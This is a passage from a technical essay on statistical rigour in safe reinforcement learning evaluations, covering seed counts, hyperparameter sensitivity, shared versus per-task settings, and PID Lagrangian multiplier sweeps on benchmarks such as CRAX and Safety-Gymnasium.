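| CarPush, TRPO, main table | 44.79 ± 2.84 | 29.11 ± 3.70 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 11 to 21 |
| CarPush, TRPO, appendix | 40.05 ± 1.69 | 34.75 ± 8.43 | 5.3 | 3.8 | −5 to 16 |

The larger difference, on RacecarGoal, is less certain (t = 1.71 with 7.8 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.13). The data are consistent with anything from a small ADRC disadvantage to an advantage of more than 50 points. In the second row, the difference is only 16 points, but the runs vary so little that t is 7.5 and chance is not a plausible explanation.

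The table includes the third row because the paper is inconsistent. An appendix table lists the second row's figures under CarGoal and gives different ones for CarPush. The appendix labels are probably correct, because the PID run with TRPO in the CarPush sweep had a violation rate of 38.4%, which is closer to the appendix's CarPush figure (40.05) than to the second row's (44.79). So TRPO with ADRC very likely beats PID control on one of the Car tasks, probably CarGoal, but it is unclear whether it does on CarPush.

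### How many seeds a comparison needs

When the interval for the difference between two methods includes zero, the methods may perform equally well, or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show how to calculate before training how many seeds an experiment needs. They note that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and that some averaged only their best runs.

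The calculation balances two errors. A false positive announces a difference that doesn't exist, and researchers usually accept a 5% chance of it. A false negative misses a real difference. Power is the chance of avoiding a false negative, and the usual target is 80%. For two methods with n runs each and a true difference Δ, the number required is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²,

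where σ₁ and σ₂ are the true standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.84 to the 80% power.

For RacecarGoal, the sum of the variances is 24.96² + 21.58² ≈ 1,089 and Δ² is about 636, so n is 13.4. A small-sample correction raises this to 15 seeds per method. With the five seeds that Zhang and colleagues used, the chance of detecting a difference of this size was only about one in three. Even 15 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes the true difference is as large as the measured one. If it is half as large, each method needs 55 seeds.

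The same square law appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Yes-or-no outcomes can require even more seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-point difference in the fraction of runs that learn the task at all would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference 369.

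Showing flatness takes more data than showing dominance, because it requires evidence that a difference is small. Suppose a researcher wants to show that two values of an ADRC gain differ by less than 10 points on RacecarGoal, and both have a standard deviation of 21.6. Even if the two averages are identical, it takes 37 seeds per value to narrow the 95% interval for their difference to ±10. Zhang and colleagues put a PPO run at about 10 GPU-hours, so a sweep of five values at this precision would take one GPU about 77 days.

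Seed variance alone could explain the 50-point range in violation rate across three values of the gain k_ap on RacecarGoal, which seemed to contradict flatness. If each value had one run and the standard deviation is 21.6 points, three runs with identical settings would spread at least that far about a quarter of the time. The published sweep therefore can't show whether the method is sensitive or robust to k_ap on this task.

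On CarPush, the rates for the same three values ranged over 70 points, and the standard deviation there is only 15.3. Chance would produce a range that wide less than 1% of the time, so the sensitivity is probably real. The zigzag across five values of c_r on CarPush could be chance, since it spans 44 points and five runs with identical settings would span 36 on average.

These estimates depend on standard deviations measured from five runs. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. Any seed count based on a five-run pilot is therefore imprecise, and it will be far too low if the pilot's results happened to be close together.

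### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues directly measured the effect of adding seeds. They trained eight methods (seven safe ones and PPO without a limit) with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. For final reward and final cost, they calculated the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over methods and tasks. The half-width averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals around the training curves overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the methods remained unclear.

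The ±22% interval is for a single method. If two methods have equal spread and five seeds each, Welch's formula gives an interval of about ±26% for the difference between them, so a difference smaller than a quarter of the average would usually be hard to distinguish from seed noise.

Tomilin and colleagues say that additional seeds help little on most tasks, and they chose ten for their main results. That assessment is reasonable for a broad benchmark, but it understates the value of extra runs when comparing settings that perform similarly. If the standard deviation stays the same, going from five seeds to ten narrows the confidence interval by 42%.

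The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift (a six-legged robot that must keep certain feet off the ground) and Walker Pathway (a two-legged one that must step around hazards). The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

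Occasional failures can also make a small sample misleading. On Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and on Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. If one run in ten fails, three runs will contain no failure 73% of the time, five runs 59% and 20 runs 12%. A researcher who sees three similar results can't tell from the interval whether the task is stable or the failures have yet to appear.

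### Rerunning identical configurations

Tetteh and Fleming made a similar measurement partly by accident. They trained a second set of MetaDrive agents to test a new calibration of their method, but the calibration never took effect. Although the two sets therefore had the same configuration, their catastrophe rates differed by 7.5 percentage points on the easy setting, 6.8 on the medium one and 8.2 on the hard one. On the four hard-setting seeds that appeared in both sets, the rates differed by 11.5 points.

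The study's main result is of the same size. On the hard setting, the added reward lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%, a reduction of 12.2 points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). The five repeat runs with the added reward averaged 27.6%, and pooling them with the original ten would cut the estimated reduction to 9.5 points. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise, which seems right.

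Runs with the same seed gave different results. In MetaDrive, there is at least one possible cause: the simulator can draw new traffic at every reset independently of the scenario seed. But reruns also diverged in FormulaOne, a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium. In five pairs of reruns on one level, returns differed by up to 47%, and in four of them one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training. On a harder level, two sets of five runs used the same seeds and settings. Over the last ten rounds of training, seed 456 had an average cost of 32.6 in one set and 12.1 in the other. The cost limit was 25, so one agent broke the constraint and the other satisfied it.

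This weakens a popular way to economise on runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends training both methods on the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If a seed that is hard for one method is also hard for the other, much of the variance cancels:

variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂,

where r is the correlation between the two methods' results across seeds. With r = 0.5 and equal spreads, pairing halves the variance. In the per-seed results that Tetteh and Fleming give for the hard MetaDrive setting, however, r is about −0.3 over ten shared seeds, so pairing would not have helped. Using the same seeds costs nothing, but researchers need to check r before they count on a smaller sample.

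### Many tasks with few seeds

Later work examined whole benchmarks rather than single tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an influential 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari 100k, a set of video games with a small training allowance. Comparing five-run averages for each game without uncertainty intervals produced false positives more than half the time. Several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis included uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting intervals for combined performance across all the games and using averages that are less sensitive to extreme runs.

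A defender of small seed counts can draw on this approach. Nobody needs a precise answer for RacecarGoal alone, the argument goes, if the method wins across a whole benchmark. The mathematics supports this up to a point. With T tasks and n seeds per task, the variance of the average advantage is

τ²/T + σ²/(T n),

where τ² is the variance of the true advantage between tasks and σ² is the variance of the difference between two single runs. For a fixed total of T × n runs, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as T grows. Spreading the runs over many tasks is therefore the better way to estimate an average over tasks.

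This argument strengthens the ADRC results. Zhang and colleagues tested three robots on four kinds of task, and with PPO, ADRC had a lower violation rate than PID control on all 12 combinations. Welch's test finds a clear difference on only five of them, and on one of those only barely. If the two methods were equally good, though, one or the other would have the lower rate on all 12 only about once in 2,000 experiments. ADRC's average advantage is 17 points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 23. The doubt about RacecarGoal hardly affects the conclusion that ADRC, at its main settings, had fewer violations across the benchmark than this configuration of PID control.

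That conclusion applies only to these 12 tasks. A claim about new tasks also depends on τ, and extra seeds can't reduce that part of the uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* reports the same limit for test maps. Estimating the gap between its two agents to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for a fixed set of 64 maps, but 178 for a claim that extends to other maps. The study concludes that such claims need more maps rather than more seeds.

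The argument also doesn't justify the hyperparameter sweeps, which had few seeds and only two tasks. A better design, requiring moderate compute, would run each setting once on each of the 12 tasks. Assuming the same spread as in the main results, the average difference between two settings would then have a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 33 for the difference between two single runs on RacecarGoal. Such a sweep could show whether a gain matters on average, but repeated runs on both RacecarGoal and CarPush would be needed to tell whether lowering k_ap from 0.1 to 0.01 helps PPO on the first and hurts it on the second.

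## One setting for every task, or a new setting for each

A multiplier setting that suits one task may fail on another. If a researcher picks a new value for each task, readers cannot see such failures in the published results, which show each task only with the value that suited it. A researcher who claims robustness on unfamiliar tasks needs one value that works on all of them.

### Two scores and the gap between them

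Suppose a researcher has tried every setting h from a grid on each of T tasks, and has a score S(e, h) for setting h on task e, with higher scores better. The score with per-task retuning takes the best setting for each task and then averages:

S_retuned = (1/T) Σ_e max_h S(e, h).

The score with one shared setting averages over the tasks first and then takes the best setting:

S_shared = max_h (1/T) Σ_e S(e, h).

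Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference:

Φ = S_retuned − S_shared.

Φ can't be negative, because a researcher who retunes for each task can always choose the shared setting. Φ is zero when one setting is best on every task.

Scores from different tasks need a common scale, since a return of 100 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Adkins and colleagues convert p, the average return over all of training, to (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅), where p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the results on that task. A score near 0 is among the worst results on the task, and a score near 1 is among the best.

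This sensitivity, Φ, measures how much an algorithm improves when it is retuned for each task instead of using the best shared setting, not how flat its performance is across settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word for flatness, calling an algorithm insensitive if its worst performance over a wide range of values is close to its best. Of the three invented methods from the discussion of robustness claims, method A was equally bad at every gain and method C worked at only one, but both have Φ = 0 because retuning for each task would not improve either. Method B has a violation rate of 22% with retuning and 30% with the best shared gain, so its Φ is 8 points.

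In the ADRC sweeps, PPO's violation rate varied by 30 points on RacecarGoal and 44 on CarPush across five values of c_r, the setting that determines how quickly the cost target tightens. Yet c_r = 0.1 was the best value on the first task and nearly the best on the second, so retuning for each task would lower the average rate by only about 2 points. Each value probably had a single run, which is too little to establish that c_r transfers between tasks, but the sweeps show that a setting can have a large effect within each task and still need little retuning between them.

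Adkins and colleagues applied their measure to PPO on five simulated robots. They varied two learning rates, the entropy coefficient and a setting that controls how far into the future the advantage estimates extend. Each setting took five values, and they ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times per robot. They then repeated the sweep for versions of PPO that rescale observations, advantages or the targets for predicted returns. Researchers often expect such rescaling to make tuning easier, because one learning rate should then suit tasks with different rewards. No version both raised the retuned score and lowered Φ. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised the score, but they also raised Φ, two of them by more than the gain in score. So the reward-scale correction in the PID Lagrangian may not remove the need to retune either.

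A second measure, from Adkins and colleagues, is the smallest number of settings that a user must tune separately for each task to reach 95% of the retuned score. For some versions of PPO, retuning three of the four settings gave nearly the full benefit, while for others retuning each additional setting helped. This measure matters for PID control because its five extra settings are a burden only if they need new values on new tasks.

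Φ depends on the tasks, the grid and the scale. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by including easy tasks on which every setting does well. Seed noise makes an algorithm look more sensitive. Suppose three settings are equally good on three tasks, so the true Φ is zero. On each task, the highest of the three noisy averages will exceed the true value by about 0.85 standard errors on average. When each setting's results are averaged across the tasks, the highest of the three averages will exceed the true value by only about 0.49. The expected Φ is therefore about 0.36 standard errors, even though retuning has no benefit.

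### A worked example with a cost limit

Tomilin and colleagues tested three values of the PID Lagrangian's proportional gain on three CRAX tasks at the easiest level, with three seeds and 500 million steps per run. The table gives the average final return, with the average final cost in brackets.

| K_P | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 (28.3) | 37.4 (23.5) | 81.2 (25.4) |
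| 10 | 34.6 (25.1) | 20.8 (25.2) | 67.9 (24.2) |
| 30 | 34.2 (25.1) | 30.1 (25.9) | 40.5 (23.2) |

K_P = 1 gives the highest return on every task, so Φ = 0 when settings are compared on return alone. However, K_P = 1 exceeds the cost limit of 25 by 3.3 on Point Goal. In safe reinforcement learning, Φ makes sense only if settings are chosen from those with an acceptable cost.

Suppose an average cost of up to 25.5 is acceptable, to allow for some noise. K_P = 1 then fails on Point Goal and K_P = 30 fails on Point Push, which leaves K_P = 10 as the only value that works on all three tasks. With so few values, percentiles are of little use, so a simpler scale divides each return by the best acceptable return on the same task (34.6, 37.4 and 81.2). The retuned score is then 1 by definition, and the shared score is

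S_shared = (34.6/34.6 + 20.8/37.4 + 67.9/81.2) / 3 ≈ (1 + 0.56 + 0.84) / 3 ≈ 0.80.

Φ is therefore about 0.20, so a user who keeps one gain for all three tasks loses about a fifth of the attainable return on average, mostly on Point Push.

The result depends on the scale. If the worst acceptable return on each task counts as 0 and the best as 1, Φ rises to 0.44, because K_P = 10 has the lowest acceptable return on Point Push and scores 0 there. The result depends even more on the cost limit. With a strict limit of 25, which is lower by half a unit (2%), no value is acceptable on all three tasks. None is acceptable on Point Goal, so that task has no best acceptable return and Φ is undefined. The other two tasks have no acceptable value in common, since only K_P = 1 is acceptable on Point Push and only 10 and 30 are acceptable on Reacher Reach.

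This comparison uses only three seeds, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about PID control. CRAX's main results include K_P = 10 with ten seeds and the same number of steps. The average costs were 24.9, 19.9 and 23.4, so K_P = 10 meets even the strict limit on all three tasks. Its return on Reacher Reach was 89.4, compared with 67.9 in the sweep, and exceeds the sweep's return for K_P = 1.

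### One setting across a whole benchmark

The main CRAX results test shared settings, because Tomilin and colleagues used one configuration per method on all eight tasks at all three difficulty levels. PID control's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 in five of the 24 combinations, but never by more than 1.5. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit once, at 25.3. Some of these tests were easy, because even PPO without a constraint stayed within the limit on two tasks at the first level. Still, the tasks range from steering a point robot to making a humanoid crouch, so the results are good evidence that one setting can keep final cost near the limit on very different tasks.

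The returns are less encouraging. On the hardest level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 7.0 and PID control's was 8.6. P3O, a safe RL method that gradually raises a cost penalty while the agent breaks the limit, reached 56.0 with a cost of 23.5. Retuning might close some of this gap, but the published sweeps don't test this because they cover only the easiest level.

Evaluations with a shared setting have a longer history outside safe reinforcement learning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a procedure with four steps:

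1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example with three seeds.
2. Put the results on a common scale. A run's score is the share of all runs on the same task that did worse.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average score across tasks.
4. Run this setting many more times on every task, and report only the new runs.

A setting may be selected partly because its runs were lucky. The last step removes that advantage, since the luck does not carry over to fresh seeds.

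Patterson and colleagues tested the procedure by running four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small control tasks. They treated these results as the truth and simulated 10,000 papers with far fewer runs each. When settings were retuned for each task using three runs per setting, the ranking of the four algorithms was wrong in 54% of simulated papers on Cliff World, 47% on Acrobot and 7% on Cartpole. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% on Acrobot. When a shared setting was chosen from three runs, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 papers.

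The comparison is somewhat biased toward the shared setting. An overall ranking averages six tasks and is easier to get right than a ranking on one, and each chosen setting received 250 runs in the final step. Rankings on individual tasks remained less consistent. The shared setting's advantage still makes sense, because choosing one setting from data on six tasks is less affected by noise than making six separate choices, each from a sixth of the data.

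A shared setting also produced lower scores, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, a neural network method, looked reliable when retuned for each task, but with the shared setting that had the best average score, it did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent could break its cost limit on such a task, and a high average on the others would not make up for that. The worked example therefore required an acceptable cost on every task.

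Patterson and colleagues also examined the less compute-intensive practice of tuning on a few tasks and using the chosen setting on the rest. They picked two of the six tasks at random, selected settings with 100 runs each, and evaluated them on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two tasks they picked, and some settings chosen this way probably did worse than random behaviour on Lunar Lander. The sweeps behind the robustness claims in safe reinforcement learning are similarly narrow, covering two tasks for ADRC and three for CRAX.

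The largest recent study supports both retuning and shared defaults. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from recorded behaviour rather than by acting themselves. They tuned ten algorithms separately on each of 114 datasets. On 49 datasets, they compared the tuned versions with the original implementations, using the published settings or the closest available ones for the originals. Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms, with IQL overtaking BCQ, and the settings that mattered most varied by dataset. Yet the default settings they derived from these tuning sweeps transferred well. Safe reinforcement learning has no sweep of comparable size from which to derive such defaults.

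A smaller study, *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), was more pessimistic. It tested agents on simplified versions of the online game Agar.io and found no single setting that was robust across all its tasks. However, one algorithm, DQN, lost little of its peak performance when the researchers moved settings between tasks. They had only three seeds per configuration, which they considered too few for an accurate estimate.

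### Fixed and automatic multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues tested how well the multiplier itself transfers. The first version of their study, from 2025, covered four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and a revision in March 2026 extended it to eight. In the revision, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ on each task. They also compared the best fixed value, the ordinary update and PID control at two cost limits. With ten seeds for each configuration, the total is

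8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

For every fixed λ, Spoor and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted both against λ. The best fixed value, λ*, is where the cost curve crosses the limit. λ* depended on the task, and return fell above it, so using a value from another task could reduce return. The values tried in the 2025 version suggest how much λ* differs between tasks. On the Circle task, in which the robot earns reward for circling, the researchers tried no value above 2. On the Goal task, they tried 25 values, 15 of them between 4 and 7.5, presumably because they were searching for λ* in that range.

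Differences in reward scale could explain some of the variation in λ* between tasks, because λ weights cost against reward. The 2025 experiments did not correct for reward scale, which Spoor and colleagues named as a main limitation. The revision did correct for it, and λ* still varied between tasks.

These findings are evidence against fixed multipliers, but not against automatic updates, which let λ settle at a different value on each task. Only the update rule's own settings, such as the learning rate η, have to transfer between tasks. In the 2025 results, the ordinary update with η = 0.035 on all four tasks matched the return and cost of the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal, and did better on Button and Push.

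An automatic rule can beat the best fixed value, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the path that training takes. The automatic multiplier starts near zero, so the agent first learns to earn reward and then corrects its cost. With a fixed λ*, the agent is cautious from the start and improves more gradually. The advantage on Push is less certain because training had not fully converged there.

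In the 2025 version, PID control produced smoother multipliers than the ordinary update. It performed better on Circle and Push but worse on Button, and on Goal it never brought cost down to the limit. The revision covered more tasks, and again neither update was consistently better across tasks or cost limits. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and that users can't simply plug it in.

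That conclusion rests on a single PID setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. The proportional gain is 2,500 times smaller than the smallest non-zero value in the PID Lagrangian paper, or 250 times smaller after adjusting for that paper's scaling of costs by one tenth. When the cost is 50 above the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.005 to λ. Stooke and colleagues had recommended PID control for its quick response, but these experiments tested something close to the ordinary update with a very slow integral term.

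Slow integration may also explain the failure on Goal. At the same violation of 50, the integral term raises λ by 0.005 per update, so λ needs about 1,000 updates to reach 5. If the rule updates λ once per batch of 20,000 steps, that takes 20 million steps, twice the length of the runs with fixed multipliers. The ordinary update's learning rate was nominally 350 times larger than this integral gain. A PID controller with larger gains might have done much better, or might have failed on other tasks. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration and that how to choose the three gains together remains an open question.

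The revised comparison also does not directly test the main claim of the PID paper, which concerned violations during training. A score from the last 5% of training leaves out the early period, when proportional control is supposed to help. The 2025 version did count violations during training, but only from the moment an agent first reached the limit, which also excludes the initial excess. A more relevant measurement comes from CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues added up the excess cost over all of training on the easiest level. PID control had less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method broke the limit. They used the same gains throughout, so this benefit did transfer across tasks.

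### The case for and against retuning

Retuning shows what a method can achieve. A method may do poorly with a shared setting only because the setting is wrong for the task, as with PID control on Goal, and a researcher testing whether an idea works at all needs to rule this out. Many users will retune anyway, because an engineer with one robot and one job has no reason to accept a compromise that also suits seven other robots. The score from a shared setting also depends on which tasks the researcher includes, since different tasks can favour a different setting and change the ranking of methods.

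A shared setting shows what a user gets without a search, which is what most people would understand by a claim that a method needs little tuning. Per-task results can't support such a claim, however good they are, because the tuning has already taken place. They also tend to be too optimistic when seeds are few. Patterson and colleagues measured how much DQN lost under each approach when settings were chosen on too little data. With ten or fewer seeds, the loss was several times larger with per-task tuning. Per-task tuning is also a safety problem when training on a real robot, because the search tries bad settings as well as good ones, and the bad ones cause accidents.

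Some benchmarks fix some settings across methods and tune others for each. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared safe methods on 72 test suites. It used the same networks and general learning rate for every method, and tuned special settings, such as the multiplier's learning rate, for each one. This gives every method a fair chance, but readers can't tell how much a method depends on its special settings unless the report also includes results for other values.

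For a robustness claim, the shared score is the more relevant of the two, but it can mislead if researchers choose the setting on the same tasks that they use to report results. It then shows only that a good compromise exists for those tasks, not that anyone could have found it in advance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) therefore recommends separate environments for developing and for comparing algorithms. It also warns against relying on aggregate results, because both sensitivity and rankings vary widely between environments. Patterson and colleagues obtained unstable rankings when they tuned on two tasks. This suggests that two tasks are too few to choose a setting for others, but it is no reason to stop separating the environments.

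CRAX is fast enough for such a test. A researcher could try the three values of K_P on four tasks with ten seeds each, choose the value with the best return among those with acceptable cost, and then run all three values on the other four tasks, again with ten seeds each. This would take 240 runs. The results on the last four tasks would show how well the chosen value works on new tasks and how much better a retuned value would have been.

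## Settings outside the multiplier, and how they interact with it

A sweep over multiplier settings keeps PPO's own settings fixed, so it tests them at only one choice of clip range, entropy coefficient and learning rate. If the multiplier settings matter more at another choice, the sweep supports a narrower robustness claim than it appears to.

### What a one-at-a-time sweep misses

Most sweeps vary one setting at a time and hold the others at their base values. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which adds a danger signal from a vision-language model to the multiplier update, reports a typical sweep. The researchers varied the signal's weight with the danger threshold fixed at 0.5, then varied the threshold with the weight fixed at 0.01, using one seed on one racing task.

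The invented returns below show what this design can miss.

| | Slow multiplier | Fast multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 0.3 | 30 | 32 |
| Clip 0.1 | 80 | 45 |

Starting from the top left, a one-at-a-time sweep finds that the smaller clip adds 50 points and the faster multiplier adds 2. It never tests the bottom right cell. If the two effects simply added up, that cell would be 82, but it is 45. At a clip of 0.1, the multiplier's speed makes a difference of 35 points. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two rows' effects:

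(45 − 80) − (32 − 30) = −37.

A factorial sweep avoids the problem by testing every combination, but its size grows exponentially with the number of settings. For k settings with v values each, a one-at-a-time sweep needs 1 + k(v − 1) configurations and a factorial sweep needs v^k. With six settings and three values each, that is 13 configurations versus 729.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the multiplier to interact with PPO's settings. Stooke and colleagues analyse Lagrangian training with an equation from 1988 that has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. With a learning rate p for the policy and η for the multiplier, the equation for a single policy parameter near its final value becomes

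ẍ + p A ẋ + p η g² x = 0,

where x is the parameter's distance from that value, ẋ and ẍ are its speed and acceleration, A is the curvature of the penalised objective, and g is how strongly cost responds to the parameter. Whether x oscillates depends on the damping ratio

ζ = (A / 2g) √(p/η).

The system oscillates when the damping ratio is below 1, and it takes more cycles to settle as the ratio falls. The ratio depends on the two learning rates only through p/η, so a policy that learns ten times more slowly needs a multiplier that also moves ten times more slowly to keep the same damping. PPO is more complicated than this equation, but a smaller clip slows the policy's changes, so a multiplier learning rate that works at a clip of 0.3 could be too fast at 0.1.

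### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin and colleagues ran two one-at-a-time sweeps on the easiest level of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds per configuration. One sweep varied five settings shared by the methods and trained for 300 million steps. The other varied each method's own safety settings and trained for 500 million. The base PPO settings came from Brax, an earlier simulator, where they had been chosen for walking and running without a cost limit.

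Final cost depended little on most settings. On Point Goal and Point Push, only one configuration of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control or FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit of 25 by more than 1.5, and that was PID control with K_P = 1. (FOCOPS is a constrained method that limits policy changes with a penalty instead of PPO's clip.) Reacher Reach had a few larger violations, and the two worst for these methods came from settings outside the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to 32.0 without an entropy bonus, and PID control's rose to 31.4 when advantages were estimated over a shorter horizon.

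Return varied much more. The table gives the average returns on Point Push after 300 million steps. The discount determines the weight given to later rewards, and the advantage setting determines how far ahead the advantage estimates extend.

| Configuration | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25.3 | 31.4 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | – |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | – |
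| Entropy coefficient 0 instead of 0.005 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 53.5 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 29.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 49.8 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 47.7 |
| Discount 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 43.2 |
| Discount 0.995 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| Advantage setting 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 19.9 | 27.6 | 47.3 |
| Advantage setting 0.99 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 48.4 |

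The clip, the entropy coefficient and the policy's learning rate mattered most for the two Lagrangian methods. By comparison, multiplier learning rates of 3, 10 and 30 gave PPO-Lagrangian returns of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7 in the longer sweep. With a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 81.2 within the cost limit, while PPO reached only 64.5 without a limit in the main results, because the unconstrained agent used the base clip of 0.3. The base configuration was evidently poor for learning to push a box.

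The clip of 0.3 also made FOCOPS look better than the Lagrangian methods. At the base settings, FOCOPS earned twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push. With a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian beat the best FOCOPS result in either sweep, which was 71.2 after 200 million more steps. On Point Goal and Reacher Reach, the smaller clip nearly closed the gap with FOCOPS's base configuration. The main results use a clip of 0.3, so their ranking of the two methods on Point Push depends on a PPO-Lagrangian setting that FOCOPS doesn't have.

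Changing the entropy coefficient alone also reverses the ranking. Raising it from 0 to 0.02 lifts PPO-Lagrangian from 4.7 to 70.1 and lowers FOCOPS from 53.5 to 29.3. The coefficient's effect depends on the method, so no single value would be fair to both.

Tomilin and colleagues tried every PPO setting in the table with both the ordinary multiplier update and PID control, which provides a similar test of the multiplier rule. If the rule interacted strongly with the PPO settings, the gap between those two columns would change from row to row. It never exceeds 9 points, while changing the PPO settings moves both columns by more than 75. On Reacher Reach the gap reaches 23 points, but PID control is ahead in some rows and behind in others. The choice between these two rules, at their base gains, therefore mattered far less to final return than the choice of clip.

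Research without cost limits had already shown that such settings matter. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in one framework and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. On-policy methods, which include PPO, learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that low-level choices strongly affect performance but usually get little discussion in papers, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Even 250,000 agents can't cover every combination, since 50 yes-or-no choices can be combined in about 10¹⁵ ways.

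### How much three seeds can establish

Three seeds are enough to show that the clip matters. On all three tasks, and for all three methods that use it (P3O is the third), return rose when the clip fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and again when it fell to 0.1. If the clip had no effect and the nine combinations of task and method were independent, all nine would show this order about once in ten million experiments. Shared seeds could make them less independent, but hardly enough to explain such agreement.

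Three seeds per setting are too few to show whether the multiplier's learning rate matters. In the CRAX seed-count experiment, intervals on Point Push were still about ±30% with ten seeds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 42% of the average return. With that much variation, the average returns of three equally good settings, each run with three seeds, would typically span about 13 points. The observed span is 16, so chance could account for all of it. But the 95% interval for the difference between any two settings would be about ±30 points, so the sweep can't rule out a large effect.

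Reacher Reach raises a further problem, because the base configuration has very different returns in different tables.

| Method | Sweep, 300 million steps, 3 seeds | Sweep, 500 million steps, 3 seeds | Main results, 500 million steps, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 38.0 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PID control | 48.8 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 28.9 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 112.9 | 120.7 | 149.4 |

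Longer training may explain the rise from the first column to the second, but not the rise from the second to the third. Seed variance could explain the gap for PPO-Lagrangian, where a difference of 43 would not be unusual with a standard deviation of 30 points. It is a less convincing explanation for FOCOPS, because the five FOCOPS configurations in the longer sweep all averaged between 121 and 131, which suggests little noise, yet the main result is 149.

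The evaluation may also have differed. The main text mentions 128 evaluation episodes, while the appendix says the reported results come from training episodes. If the evaluation used each policy's most likely action, without the randomness of training, an arm that has to stay close to a target could score much higher, while a robot driving between goals might score about the same. That would fit Point Goal, where the sweep and main returns differ by less than 1 point for all four methods. But the paper doesn't say whether the evaluation removed this randomness.

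The task may also have changed. In an earlier version of the paper, PPO-Lagrangian's return on the easiest level of Reacher Reach was 197.2. On that level, the cost of PPO without a limit rose from 41.5 to 84.8 between the two versions, while its return barely changed, so the cost rules or the hazards were probably different. PPO Sauté, which adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, has the same figures in both versions, including a return of 176.6 on Reacher Reach, but the new sweep gives 24.8 for the same settings. PPO Sauté's main results therefore probably come from the older task. The paper does not explain the mismatch for the other four methods.

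Comparisons within one sweep are still informative if all its runs used the same task and procedure, but comparing a sweep with the main results is unreliable on Reacher Reach. The improvement from a smaller clip on that task may also partly reflect faster learning, since the base configuration was still improving after 300 million steps. Faster learning is a weak explanation on Point Push, because PPO-Lagrangian's base return was only 32.1 after 500 million steps in the sweep and 26.6 in the main results.

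### Do the multiplier settings matter little, or was the test too weak?

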